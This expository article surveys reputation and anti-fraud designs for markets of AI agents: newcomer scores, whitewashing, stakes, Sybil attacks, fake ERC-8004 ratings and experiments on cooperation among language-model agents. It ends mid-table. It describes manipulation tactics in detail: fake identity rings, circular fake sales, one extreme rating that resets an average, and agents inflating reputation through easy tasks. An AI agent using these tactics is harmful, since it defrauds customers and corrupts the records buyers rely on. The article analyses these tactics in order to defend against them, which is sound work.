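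A better estimate would start from the records of similar agents. Suppose Harbour Agents, which runs Shop 17 and 39 other shops, opens one more with the same model, instructions and tools, and that its existing shops deliver in 98% of their sales. A platform could treat this record as ten imaginary sales, with 9.8 successes and 0.2 failures, so the new shop would start at 0.98. If it then failed in five of its first ten real sales, its score would drop to 0.74. After 100 real sales with 50 failures, its score would be 0.54, and the imaginary sales would have little effect. The number of imaginary sales should depend on how similar the platform judges the shops to be. Ten would be too many if the new shop ran different software, so the platform should verify the shop's configuration before using the other shops' record.

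Tests can also provide early evidence. Chishti and colleagues suggest giving new agents demonstration tasks or restricting them to jobs in an isolated environment where they can do little damage. They warn that agents can pass familiar tests without being competent, so the tasks would have to keep changing.

None of this helps a newcomer that nobody hires. The strict filter in Cairn's simulations required a minimum level of confidence, which an agent without ratings can't have. If all buyers used it, they would shut out every new agent, however good. A newcomer could be an old cheat under a new name, so buyers may have reason to limit its first jobs, but not to refuse it all work. A buyer could order a $10 lens cap before a $200 camera, or a platform could send a small share of low-value orders to unrated sellers and cover the losses.

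## Abandoning a bad reputation: newcomers, entry costs and stakes

A seller with a bad record can drop its name and return under a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. This can benefit the seller even if buyers are wary of newcomers. Under Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula, which gives newcomers a score of 0.5, a seller that failed in eight of its first ten deals would double its score by starting again.

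A platform could discourage whitewashing, where members rejoin under a new identity to escape a bad score, by giving newcomers a lower starting score. But this would also hurt honest newcomers. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) models a community with four possible starting scores. Higher starting scores made members better off overall because newcomers got better treatment, but they also gave members more to gain from whitewashing.

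*Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (2013) calls a rating system "whitewashing-proof" if a new account costs more than a low-rated user would gain by opening one. The paper's design keeps that gain small, so even a modest cost is enough. In general, though, making a bad rating less harmful to the user also makes it a weaker deterrent.

An operator can give an AI agent a new name in seconds. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) list costly identity among eight conditions that reputation depends on, and argue that AI agents don't meet it because their identities cost nothing to create or discard. But a marketplace can choose what to charge for a name, so whether agents meet this condition depends partly on the marketplace's design.

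### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner each round, and newcomers replace a fixed share of players after each round. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Players can see everything their partner has done under its current name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

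If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who defected would gain 1 point, then lose 2 points in the next round. When new names are free, the defector avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

The players could instead agree that if anyone defects once, everyone will defect forever. This deters cheating without mistreating newcomers, but one mistake or one malicious player ends cooperation for everybody. Shorter punishments don't solve the problem, because in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

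Friedman and Resnick's more robust arrangement is "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with each other but defect against newcomers in some rounds, while newcomers cooperate anyway. A veteran who cheats and changes names faces these defections again as a newcomer. If 10% of players leave after each round, in a large population where mistakes are rare, veterans defect against newcomers in about 58% of rounds under the model's formula, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable.

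The dues are wasteful because the veteran gains 1 point while the newcomer loses 2. At this rate of turnover, they reduce the total payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation. Most of the newcomers who lose points this way have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes are rare, no stable arrangement does significantly better than one in which veterans exploit newcomers. Veterans must expect to do enough better than newcomers that they won't cheat and start again under a new identity. Exploiting newcomers is the most efficient way to create this gap because it raises veterans' payoffs as well as lowering newcomers'. Restricting newcomers to small deals is less efficient because it makes them worse off without benefiting anyone.

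People also distrust newcomers outside the model. Some eBay sellers shipped to veteran buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. In online trades of *Magic* playing cards, the newcomer had to send a card first. After an impostor deceived a support group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were such parents, but the suspicion put some newcomers off.

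A platform might avoid charging honest newcomers if it could recognise returning cheats. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) mentions a proposal to identify them by their habits, which they may keep after changing names. Recognising AI agents this way would be harder, because an operator can change an agent's habits along with its name.

### One name that nobody can replace

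As a remedy, Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one in each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. People can still use ordinary names, but others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Using the special identifier therefore commits a person to keeping it, so others can trust newcomers from the start.

The intermediary has to know who is asking, but it doesn't have to know which name that person will use. Friedman and Resnick achieve this with a blind signature:

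1. The person creates a new pair of keys and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. She sends the disguised key to the intermediary, signing the request with a key tied to her real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that it hasn't already certified a name for her, then signs the disguised key.
4. She removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on her new public key.

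Other people can check the signature, but even the intermediary can't tell from it whose key it is. The intermediary could guess whose it is if the key's owner started using the name immediately, so she should wait a random length of time first.

Someone also has to decide how large an arena should be. If it covers every online auction, a cheat can't escape a bad reputation by moving to another site, but others can link a seller's activities across sites. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys and wants to keep the two businesses apart.

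The scheme limits identifiers by counting people. It can't give one to each AI agent, because anyone can make another agent. A market could allow each person one agent, or put all of an operator's agents under a single identifier. Either way, a cheat could pay other people to request identifiers on its behalf. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend their real identity, but a cheat who can steal $50,000 could offer them a lot of money.

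*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a stricter, non-anonymous version. Before an agent could enter a market, its identifier would have to be tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and the same would apply to any agents it helped create.

### The cost of starting again

If names remain replaceable, the market needs to know how much a new one should cost. As an illustration, suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating a customer. Its good name earns it $5 more per job than a new name would, and it discounts later income by 5% per job (a discount factor of 0.95). If it cheats and starts again, it needs eight jobs to rebuild its reputation. The premium it loses in the meantime is worth

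5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁸) ≈ $32.

Cheating therefore leaves the agent about $18 ahead. An $18 entry cost for the new name would cancel this profit, and so would an $18 stake, a deposit the agent forfeits if someone proves it cheated. The required amount depends heavily on how quickly the agent can earn trust under a new name.

| Jobs needed to rebuild | Lost premium | Entry cost or stake needed |
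|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | $41 |
| 8 | $32 | $18 |
| 15 | $51 | None |

Even a perfectly patient agent would lose only $40 over eight jobs, so it would still have to post a stake of at least $10. If customers could prove only half of all frauds, the stake would have to rise from $18 to $68, because the agent would keep both its name and its stake whenever a fraud went unproven.

How fast an agent can cheat matters even more. If the agent could cheat ten customers before the first one complained, it would gain $500 and lose the same $32 premium, so deterring it would take a stake of $468. The stake therefore has to grow with the total an agent could take before anyone stops it.

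### When a better reputation makes fraud more tempting

In this example, the agent could gain $50 from a fraud whatever its reputation. But customers usually trust a well-known agent with more money, which gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. It describes an agent's record by its reputation level (how good its ratings are) and its maturity (how much recent evidence supports them). Both run from 0 to 1.

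An agent with a higher level or maturity gets more business. In the paper's simulations, the value entrusted to an agent is the square root of the product of its level and maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 handles 0.3 units of value if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 units if its maturity is 0.9.

In each period, the agent chooses between honest work and a one-off fraud. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings. If it commits fraud, it keeps part of the value entrusted to it, forfeits its stake and pays a fixed cost to recover. It then continues with a worse reputation or starts again under a new name.

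Gatta and colleagues first calculate the stake needed to deter an agent that considers only the current period:

stake threshold = (θ − f − κR/v) / (1 − a)

- θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent can steal.
- f is its fee for honest work, as a share of that value.
- κR is the fixed cost of recovering after a fraud.
- v is the value entrusted to an agent with full reputation and maturity.
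- a is the cost per period of locking up one unit of stake, such as the interest the agent could have earned on it.

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, κR = 0.1, v = 1 and a = 0.02, the threshold is 0.35/0.98, or about 0.36. The agent would have to deposit 36 cents for every dollar entrusted to it. With that deposit, the agent earns about 4.3 cents whether it commits fraud or works honestly.

The formula leaves out future income. An agent that expects to keep earning fees has more to lose, so a smaller stake may be enough. The formula also leaves out the cost of doing good work, which makes honesty less profitable and would raise the threshold.

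To include future income, Gatta and colleagues consider the case in which reputations change extremely slowly. Temptation then grows with reputation if

θ − s > (f − as) / (1 − β),

where s is the stake per unit of entrusted value and β is the discount factor per period. The left side is what the agent gains by stealing one unit, after losing its stake. The right side is the present value of the fees it would earn by continuing to handle that unit honestly, minus the cost of locking up the stake.

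Suppose there is no stake, the agent can steal half of what it handles, and its fee is 5%. If β is 0.95, each dollar it handles per period earns fees worth $1 today, while stealing brings only 50 cents, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest. If β is 0.85, the fees are worth only 33 cents, so stealing brings more.

Not every agent with a β of 0.85 will steal. If starting again costs $100, an agent entrusted with $100 would lose money by stealing $50. An agent entrusted with $1,000 would make $400 by stealing, compared with $333 from honest work. The second agent therefore has the stronger motive to cheat, even if a customer chose it for its longer record.

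A stake reduces the gain from fraud but also makes honest work less profitable. Locking up $1 costs *a* per period, or *a*/(1 − *β*) in present value. With *β* = 0.95, this is 50 cents if *a* is 0.025 and $1.50 if *a* is 0.075. In the second case, the holding costs exceed the dollar that the agent would forfeit, so a larger stake can make fraud more tempting for agents that handle a lot of money. Gatta and colleagues show that in the slow-change case, a larger stake still never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as *a* is smaller than the fee *f*. They leave open what happens when stakes are so expensive that honest work is no longer profitable.

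One of their simulated cases, with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κR = 0.05, β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, shows how much future income matters. Under their slow-change formula, fraud pays without a stake once the agent handles more than about 45% of the maximum value. A stake of about 8% would prevent this, while the one-period formula gives 61%. But the slow-change formula assumes that a cheat who starts again practically never rebuilds its reputation. An AI agent might rebuild its reputation in a day, and would then need a larger stake.

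Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which fraud was profitable. Fraud was also profitable in fewer cases when the cheat had to start again under a new name than when it kept its old name and part of its record. Simple averages such as the beta score are therefore risky, because they would barely fall if an agent with a long good record stole once. A proven fraud should lower an agent's score much more than an ordinary failed delivery.

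When ratings changed faster, the simple pattern broke down, and a better reputation could raise temptation in some cases and lower it in others.

The model also predicts that a larger stake leads agents that never cheat to spend less on quality, because extra business brings in less profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents fraud. In the model, agents with high ratings make less effort because a better rating would gain them less, while agents with more mature records make more. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on data from real agent markets.

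### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy can exclude honest participants as well as cheats.

| Remedy | Effect on a cheat | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Has to pay for every new name | Poor or occasional traders, and agents made for one errand |
| Stake | Loses a deposit after proven fraud | Operators without spare capital |
| Slow growth of trust | Takes longer to rebuild a reputation | Newcomers who can't live on small jobs |
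| Cap on value entrusted | Can steal less at once | Customers with large jobs, and agents able to do them |
| Escrow | Can't take the payment before delivery | Sellers who need money in advance |

An entry fee is simple because nobody has to decide who cheated. But a single fee can be too high for poor traders and too low to deter rich ones from cheating. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee large enough to stop a rich player from cheating for 1 point would feel like a loss of about 111 points to a poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 points in the whole game and so would never join. The market could share the fees among its members, but people who leave early wouldn't get their money back, and others might stay just to collect a share.

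A stake is cheaper for honest agents because they eventually get it back, but someone has to decide when an agent forfeits it. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found an agent malicious or negligent, the bond would go to the victim or an insurance pool. An overseer that makes mistakes would also take money from honest agents.

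*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) narrows what the judge has to decide to whether the company that provides an agent kept a specific promise. The company registers the promise, such as a limit on what the agent may do, and deposits a reserve before anyone uses the agent. A blockchain program records the payout and a fingerprint of the promise's terms, so the company can't change them later. Software records the agent's actions, and verifiers rule on users' claims. A specific promise is easier to judge than general good conduct, but it doesn't protect users from harms it leaves out.

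Agents shouldn't set their own stakes, because they would benefit from lower ones. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents write many of the rules of their simulated economy, but humans set the minimum stakes.

If trust grows slowly, a cheat that takes a new name has to work longer before that name is worth as much as the old one. However, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A market could counter this by weighting ratings by the money involved. It could also require a new agent to wait a month before handling large sums, since software can complete a thousand small jobs overnight.

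A cap directly addresses the problem in *Tempting the Agent*. In the example with a β of 0.85 and a restart cost of $100, fraud becomes the better choice once the agent handles more than $600, so a $600 cap would keep it honest. The cap would have to apply to the agent's total across all customers, unlike Shop 17's $500 limit, which applies to each sale.

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This would have protected the buyer of Shop 17's missing camera even if the shop had no reputation. But someone still has to settle disputes, and Friedman and Resnick point out that escrow services add significant transaction costs. Those costs could outweigh the benefit when an agent makes thousands of small purchases.

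Escrow also does little if an agent has to control a client's money before anyone can check the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that charges $20 to convert $10,000 into another currency. Holding back the fee protects only the $20. For such jobs, Hua and colleagues add an underwriter, a company that charges a premium and promises to compensate the client for specified losses. The underwriter can also require the agent's provider to post collateral before the client's money is released.

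If the agent had a 1% chance of losing the whole $10,000, the expected loss would be $100, so the premium would have to exceed $100. The client would then learn that a $20 service carries at least $100 of risk. An underwriter would probably charge a new agent even more, because the agent has no record from which to estimate the risk.

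## Fake identities and fake ratings

When identities are easy to create, one operator can control many of them to distort a system that counts identities or their ratings. This is a Sybil attack. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it a basic threat to open networks, including networks of AI agents.

Suppose an operator sets up ten selling agents, and each gives one good rating to each of the other nine. None of them has sold anything, but under the beta formula each scores 10/11, or 0.91. An honest shop with 18 good sales and 2 bad ones scores only 0.86. If the ten agents then each give that shop a bad rating, its score falls to 0.59.

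Giving more weight to raters with good reputations slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, a rating from an agent with no record has no weight, so the ten agents can't raise one another's scores at first. But if each first makes one honest sale and gets one good report, its rating of another agent counts as a quarter of a full report. Nine such ratings raise an agent's score from 0.67 to 0.81. Ratings in the next round carry more weight because the raters have higher scores.

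### Telling participants apart without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur asked whether members of a network can tell that two identities belong to different parties when no central authority vouches for them.

One test is to make every identity use a limited resource at the same moment, such as computing power to solve a puzzle. A party with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can then pass as about ρ members. If the network admits phones, a data centre with the power of 10,000 phones can pose as about 10,000 members. If the tests don't happen at the same time, one machine can pass them one after another and create any number of identities.

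Members could instead accept anyone vouched for by enough existing members. But an attacker who gets enough fakes accepted can use them to vouch for the rest. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate.

### Why a better formula isn't enough

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that a large class of scoring formulas can't make fake identities useless in a market that can't recognise them. They represent a market as a map in which arrows show how much each agent trusts each of the others. A reputation function turns this map into scores. The proof covers functions that are symmetric and not trivial. A function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of arrows, so that swapping the agents' names would swap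 their scores. It is trivial if it never ranks one agent above another.

The proof works by copying the market:

1. Take any market in which a symmetric function ranks an honest agent, Ann, above a cheat, Max.
2. Max creates a fake version of every agent, including Ann and himself, and copies all the arrows between them.
3. The real Ann and the fake Ann now have identical positions in identical patterns, so the function must give them the same score.
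4. Max controls an agent that ranks as high as Ann, although no honest agent trusts it.

A function can avoid this by measuring trust outward from a party the buyer has chosen. No arrow leads from the real market into Max's copy, so the fake Ann gets no trust.

One such function treats trust like water flowing through pipes. Suppose a buyer trusts an auditor with 5 units, and the auditor trusts Max with 2. Max's ten agents can claim to trust each other with 1,000 units each, but at most 2 units of the buyer's trust can reach any of them, so none can score above 2. But all ten could score 2, which would fool a buyer who counted how many agents with that score recommended a seller. EigenTrust uses a related idea by reserving a share of trust for agents chosen in advance.

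When scores start from a trusted party, honest newcomers also score zero if they haven't dealt with anyone connected to that party. If each buyer starts from a different party, buyers will disagree about the same seller, and such disagreement made cooperation collapse under several of the assessment rules that Hilbe and colleagues tested. A platform can prevent this disagreement by choosing one starting point for everyone, but it then becomes a central authority whose choice determines who can earn a reputation.

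### ERC-8004, an open registry for agents

Ethereum, a public blockchain, hosts a large test of a reputation system with open membership. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposed the system as a way for agents to find and assess each other across organisations without prior trust. The version now in use consists of three registries, each a program on the blockchain.

| Registry | What it holds | Who can write to it |
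|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent and a link to a file describing it | Anyone can register an agent; its owner and approved operators can update the link |
| Reputation | Ratings, with optional links to evidence | Any account except those of the agent's owner and approved operators |
| Validation | Independent checks of an agent's work | The owner or an operator requests a check; only the validator named in the request can answer |

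The rules for ratings used to be stricter. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise its client to rate it. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. It acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible, since an operator can authorise its own fake identities. The requirement made it harder to attack a competitor, but it also let a dishonest agent avoid complaints by withholding authorisation.

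The registry now in use no longer requires raters to put down a deposit or have an established account, as confirmed in *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, a May 2026 guide from the software company Quicknode. The guide warns that an attacker can use many new accounts to flood its own agent with praise or a competitor with complaints.

*ERC-8004* leaves it to users to combine ratings into a score, decide which raters to believe and filter out fakes. In the standard's forum discussion, a participant said that people would always combine several ratings and perhaps weight them by the rater's reputation, which is hard to do on a blockchain. The designers expected other companies to build services for this. The standard also leaves penalties for dishonest validators to others, and can't guarantee that an agent does what is advertised in its file.

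### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two similar blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data run from the launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. They could not study validation because they found no working validation registry on any of the three chains.

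| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rating accounts flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

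Most of the 173,473 identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had never linked to a description file, compared with 37% on Base. Most identities on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but few of the files listed a service. A single template, describing an AI trading agent, accounted for 49,187 identities, almost all on that chain.

A placeholder may be legitimate, since some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had received. Ratings for placeholders are harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file when the study ended, so buyers couldn't learn from the registry what these agents did or how to reach them.

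The ratings also measured different things. The registry accepts almost any number, and users entered scores out of 5, scores out of 100, pass-or-fail results and revenue in dollars. Averaging these numbers produces nonsense, and it also makes an attack easy. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves its average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

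Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by adding several perfect scores. If the agent has n ratings averaging m, raising the average to τ would take n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90. Most agents had so few ratings that the typical one could reach 90 with a single perfect score. The median transaction fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

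There was also little evidence that raters had used the agents they rated. At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of raters had ever made the kind of transfer that x402, a payment system for software, relies on. Some raters might have used free services or paid in another way, but a buyer couldn't tell this from the registry.

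### How the study looked for fake raters

A new account needs money to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's account to the account that first funded it, and flagged raters whose money came from a common source. They excluded sources that were blockchain programs rather than ordinary accounts.

This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may appear to have a common funder, and the study mentions no exclusion for exchanges. The study also doesn't estimate how many flagged accounts were honest. The method would miss an operator who funded each account from a different source. The shares of accounts flagged as suspect could therefore be too high or too low.

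The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a single program. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. These 20 accounts produced about three quarters of all ratings on that chain.

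The flagged ratings didn't always help the agents that received them. Xiong and colleagues recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, but on BNB Smart Chain they had lowered it by 9.1, and on Base they had made almost no difference. Some of the flagged ratings may therefore have been automated filler rather than attempts to promote particular agents.

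The study also doesn't show that anyone lost money. Among agents on Base with identifiable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but attackers would have little incentive to steal it. Larger sums would give them more reason to exploit the same weaknesses.

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations, which they haven't built or tested:

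1. Define one test of whether an identity belongs to a working agent, and hide those that fail it from searches.
2. Give each type of rating a fixed unit and range, and define one standard overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a method that limits the effect of extreme scores and of any one rater. On Base, one account had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
4. Require evidence of a real interaction, or at least count ratings with and without evidence separately.
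5. Make it more expensive to influence a score as the value that depends on it rises.
6. Provide a standard filter that groups accounts by common funding or verified identity, limits each group's influence, and stops owners from rating their agents through accounts they funded.

Combining an agent's ratings from several chains would not solve these problems. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different chains, and warn that sharing scores would spread manipulation from the weakest chain to the others. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's registrations across chains through one non-transferable identity, whereas an owner can sell an ERC-8004 identity along with its ratings. The owner of a non-transferable identity might still sell its private key.

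### Ratings tied to a real transaction

Requiring a payment before a rating stops people from rating agents they have never dealt with. But an operator can have one of its agents buy from another. The operator gets the price back, so the fake rating costs only what other parties receive. If a marketplace charges a 5% commission, ten fake sales at $200 each cost $100. If the buyer pays the seller directly without a commission, the same sales may cost only a few cents.

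The market also has to verify the payment. In ERC-8004, raters can write anything in the proof-of-payment field. On Base, 92.6% of ratings that claimed a payment came from flagged accounts, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that the payment went to the rated agent before the rating. This can be difficult when agents use escrow. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a particular payment, 668 cited a payment to the same shared escrow account, so the payment alone didn't show which agent the client had hired.

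A conversation is weaker evidence than a payment. HOL's *Agent Feedback (ERC-8004)* describes a service that submits a rating only after a chat session, and may require a minimum number of messages. This would filter out the crudest fakes, but an operator could easily have its own agents chat with each other before submitting ratings.

### Influence that costs more as stakes rise

To deter fraud, a reputation system must make faking a reputation cost more than a cheat can steal with it. Suppose an agent could use ten fake ratings to take $5,000 from customers, and each rater must put down a deposit, which they lose if someone proves the rating false. If one in five fake ratings is proven false, each deposit would have to be more than $2,500. Few honest customers would risk that much to leave a review that earns them nothing.

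Weighting ratings by the amount paid burdens honest customers less, because they have already paid. With a 5% commission, an operator would pay $5,000 in commissions on $100,000 of fake sales. A market that requires a given amount of trade before trusting an agent with $5,000 can therefore calculate how well protected it is. Without a commission or some other cost that the operator can't recover, weighting by payment adds almost no protection, because the operator can send the same money back and forth.

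### Limits on any one rater

A market can count only the latest rating from each account, so that 1,181 ratings of one agent from the same account count as one. It can also use the median instead of the average, which means an attacker needs about as many ratings as the honest raters have given. That isn't hard if accounts are free. If an agent has 20 honest ratings of 60, 21 fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100, and the fees on Base would be about six cents.

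The limit therefore has to apply to whoever controls the accounts. One way is to group accounts by their source of money, but operators who know the rule can fund accounts separately. Quicknode's scoring formula gives less weight to ratings from accounts with little history. An attack then takes longer to prepare, but an operator can still open a hundred accounts now and use them in six months.

### One person, many agents

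Personhood credentials, described in *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), would supply the authority that Douceur found missing. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are. As with Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, a website can limit each person to one lasting pseudonym, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link that person's activities across sites.

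Such credentials would also protect raters' privacy better than tracing their money does. Every ERC-8004 rating publicly links the rater's account to the agent it rated, and *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes anonymous credentials to address this. But if raters' accounts became anonymous, nobody could look for fakes by tracing common funders, so proof that each rater is a different person would matter more.

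With personhood credentials, the operator of the ten agents in the first example would get one vote instead of ten. If sellers also had to present a credential, the platform would see the same pseudonym on both sides of a fake sale and could reject the rating. The operator could still pay other people to lend their credentials, as with once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. At $20 each, ten fake raters would cost $200, too little to deter a $5,000 fraud. A person might also obtain several credentials if the platform accepted more than one issuer.

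A limit of one vote per person doesn't determine how many agents each person may run. If the platform allowed only one agent per person, Harbour Agents couldn't run its 40 shops under one person's credential. It could ask 40 employees to register one agent each, but the pseudonyms would then hide that the shops had the same operator. The platform would still need a separate record of which company runs which agents.

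Giving each person one vote also discards useful evidence. Suppose one customer's agents buy 500 translations from a seller, while another customer buys one. If each customer gets one vote, the platform ignores most of what the first has learned. If every purchase counts equally, the first customer has 500 times as much influence. A compromise would be to let the weight of a person's ratings grow more slowly than their purchases, for example with the square root, so that 500 purchases count as about 22.

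Finally, a personhood credential doesn't show that its holder is honest or that a human wrote the rating. A person could let an agent post ratings for them. And ten real people who agree to praise each other's agents would pass every personhood check, so a platform would still have to look for groups whose good ratings come mostly from each other.

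## Whether language-model agents respond to reputation

A record deters cheating only if the agent or its operator responds to it. Researchers can test whether agents respond by having the same agents play the same game with and without a record. Five experiments since 2024 have come close to this test, with language models playing for points or imaginary credits. The results vary a lot between models and sometimes depend on a single word in the instructions.

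### Ten generations of a donation game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early test on three models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donation game. In each round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, and none knew when the game would end. They were instructed to finish with as many units as possible.

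The donor saw what share of the recipient's resources the recipient had given away in the previous round. It also saw what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times per model, with ten generations in each run.

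Only the Claude groups became clearly more cooperative on average, and they did so in three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some level of generosity or it will end up defecting, but five runs are too few to establish that. One Claude strategy from the first generation began by giving 40%, and one from the tenth began by giving 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies began by giving 20% and 6%.

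The record seems to have mattered somewhat. When donors saw only one step of it, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents and stopped increasing among the Gemini agents. But Vallinder and Hughes didn't report a version with no record. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Each group may therefore have drifted towards its model's default tendencies, whatever the record showed.

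In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Claude groups ended up richer with this option than without it, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

### Switching reputation off

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). RepuNet allows a more direct comparison because the researchers could remove parts of it. They used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, and told half that they were self-interested and half that they were altruistic.

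After each meeting, a RepuNet agent assesses its partner and itself, in words and with a score from −1 to 1. It can then gossip about the partner to another agent, which rates how credible the gossip is. Each agent also decides whether to keep its link to a partner, so an agent with a bad reputation can lose future meetings.

The agents played three games. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that would inconvenience them. In the third, a trustee doubled an investor's money and could then break its promise about how to share it. Ren and colleagues ran each version five times, stopping each run once cooperation had levelled off. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five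 rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without RepuNet, cooperation almost disappeared, even though half the agents had altruistic instructions. Gossip added little to the full system, perhaps because it rarely exposed bad behavior. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. RepuNet also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two other models, from 10% to 95% for Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

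These comparisons show that the package works in these games, but not why. Ren and colleagues removed the assessments of self and of others together and never removed partner choice alone. Agents may have been protecting their reputations, or cooperators may have found each other and avoided the rest. The prompts could also have increased cooperation directly, since asking an agent to describe how others see it reminds it to behave well.

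Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents, so they gave all their agents a selfish goal. The agents played a donation game in which the donor could give up 1 point for the recipient to gain 5. The prompt described the game as endless, but each run lasted eight rounds. No pair met twice, and only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did.

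In the version with gossip, the recipient then sent everyone a message in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. These messages went into a shared log, which later donors could read before deciding whether to give. No central authority recorded the agents' actions. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the last four models as reasoning models.

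| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
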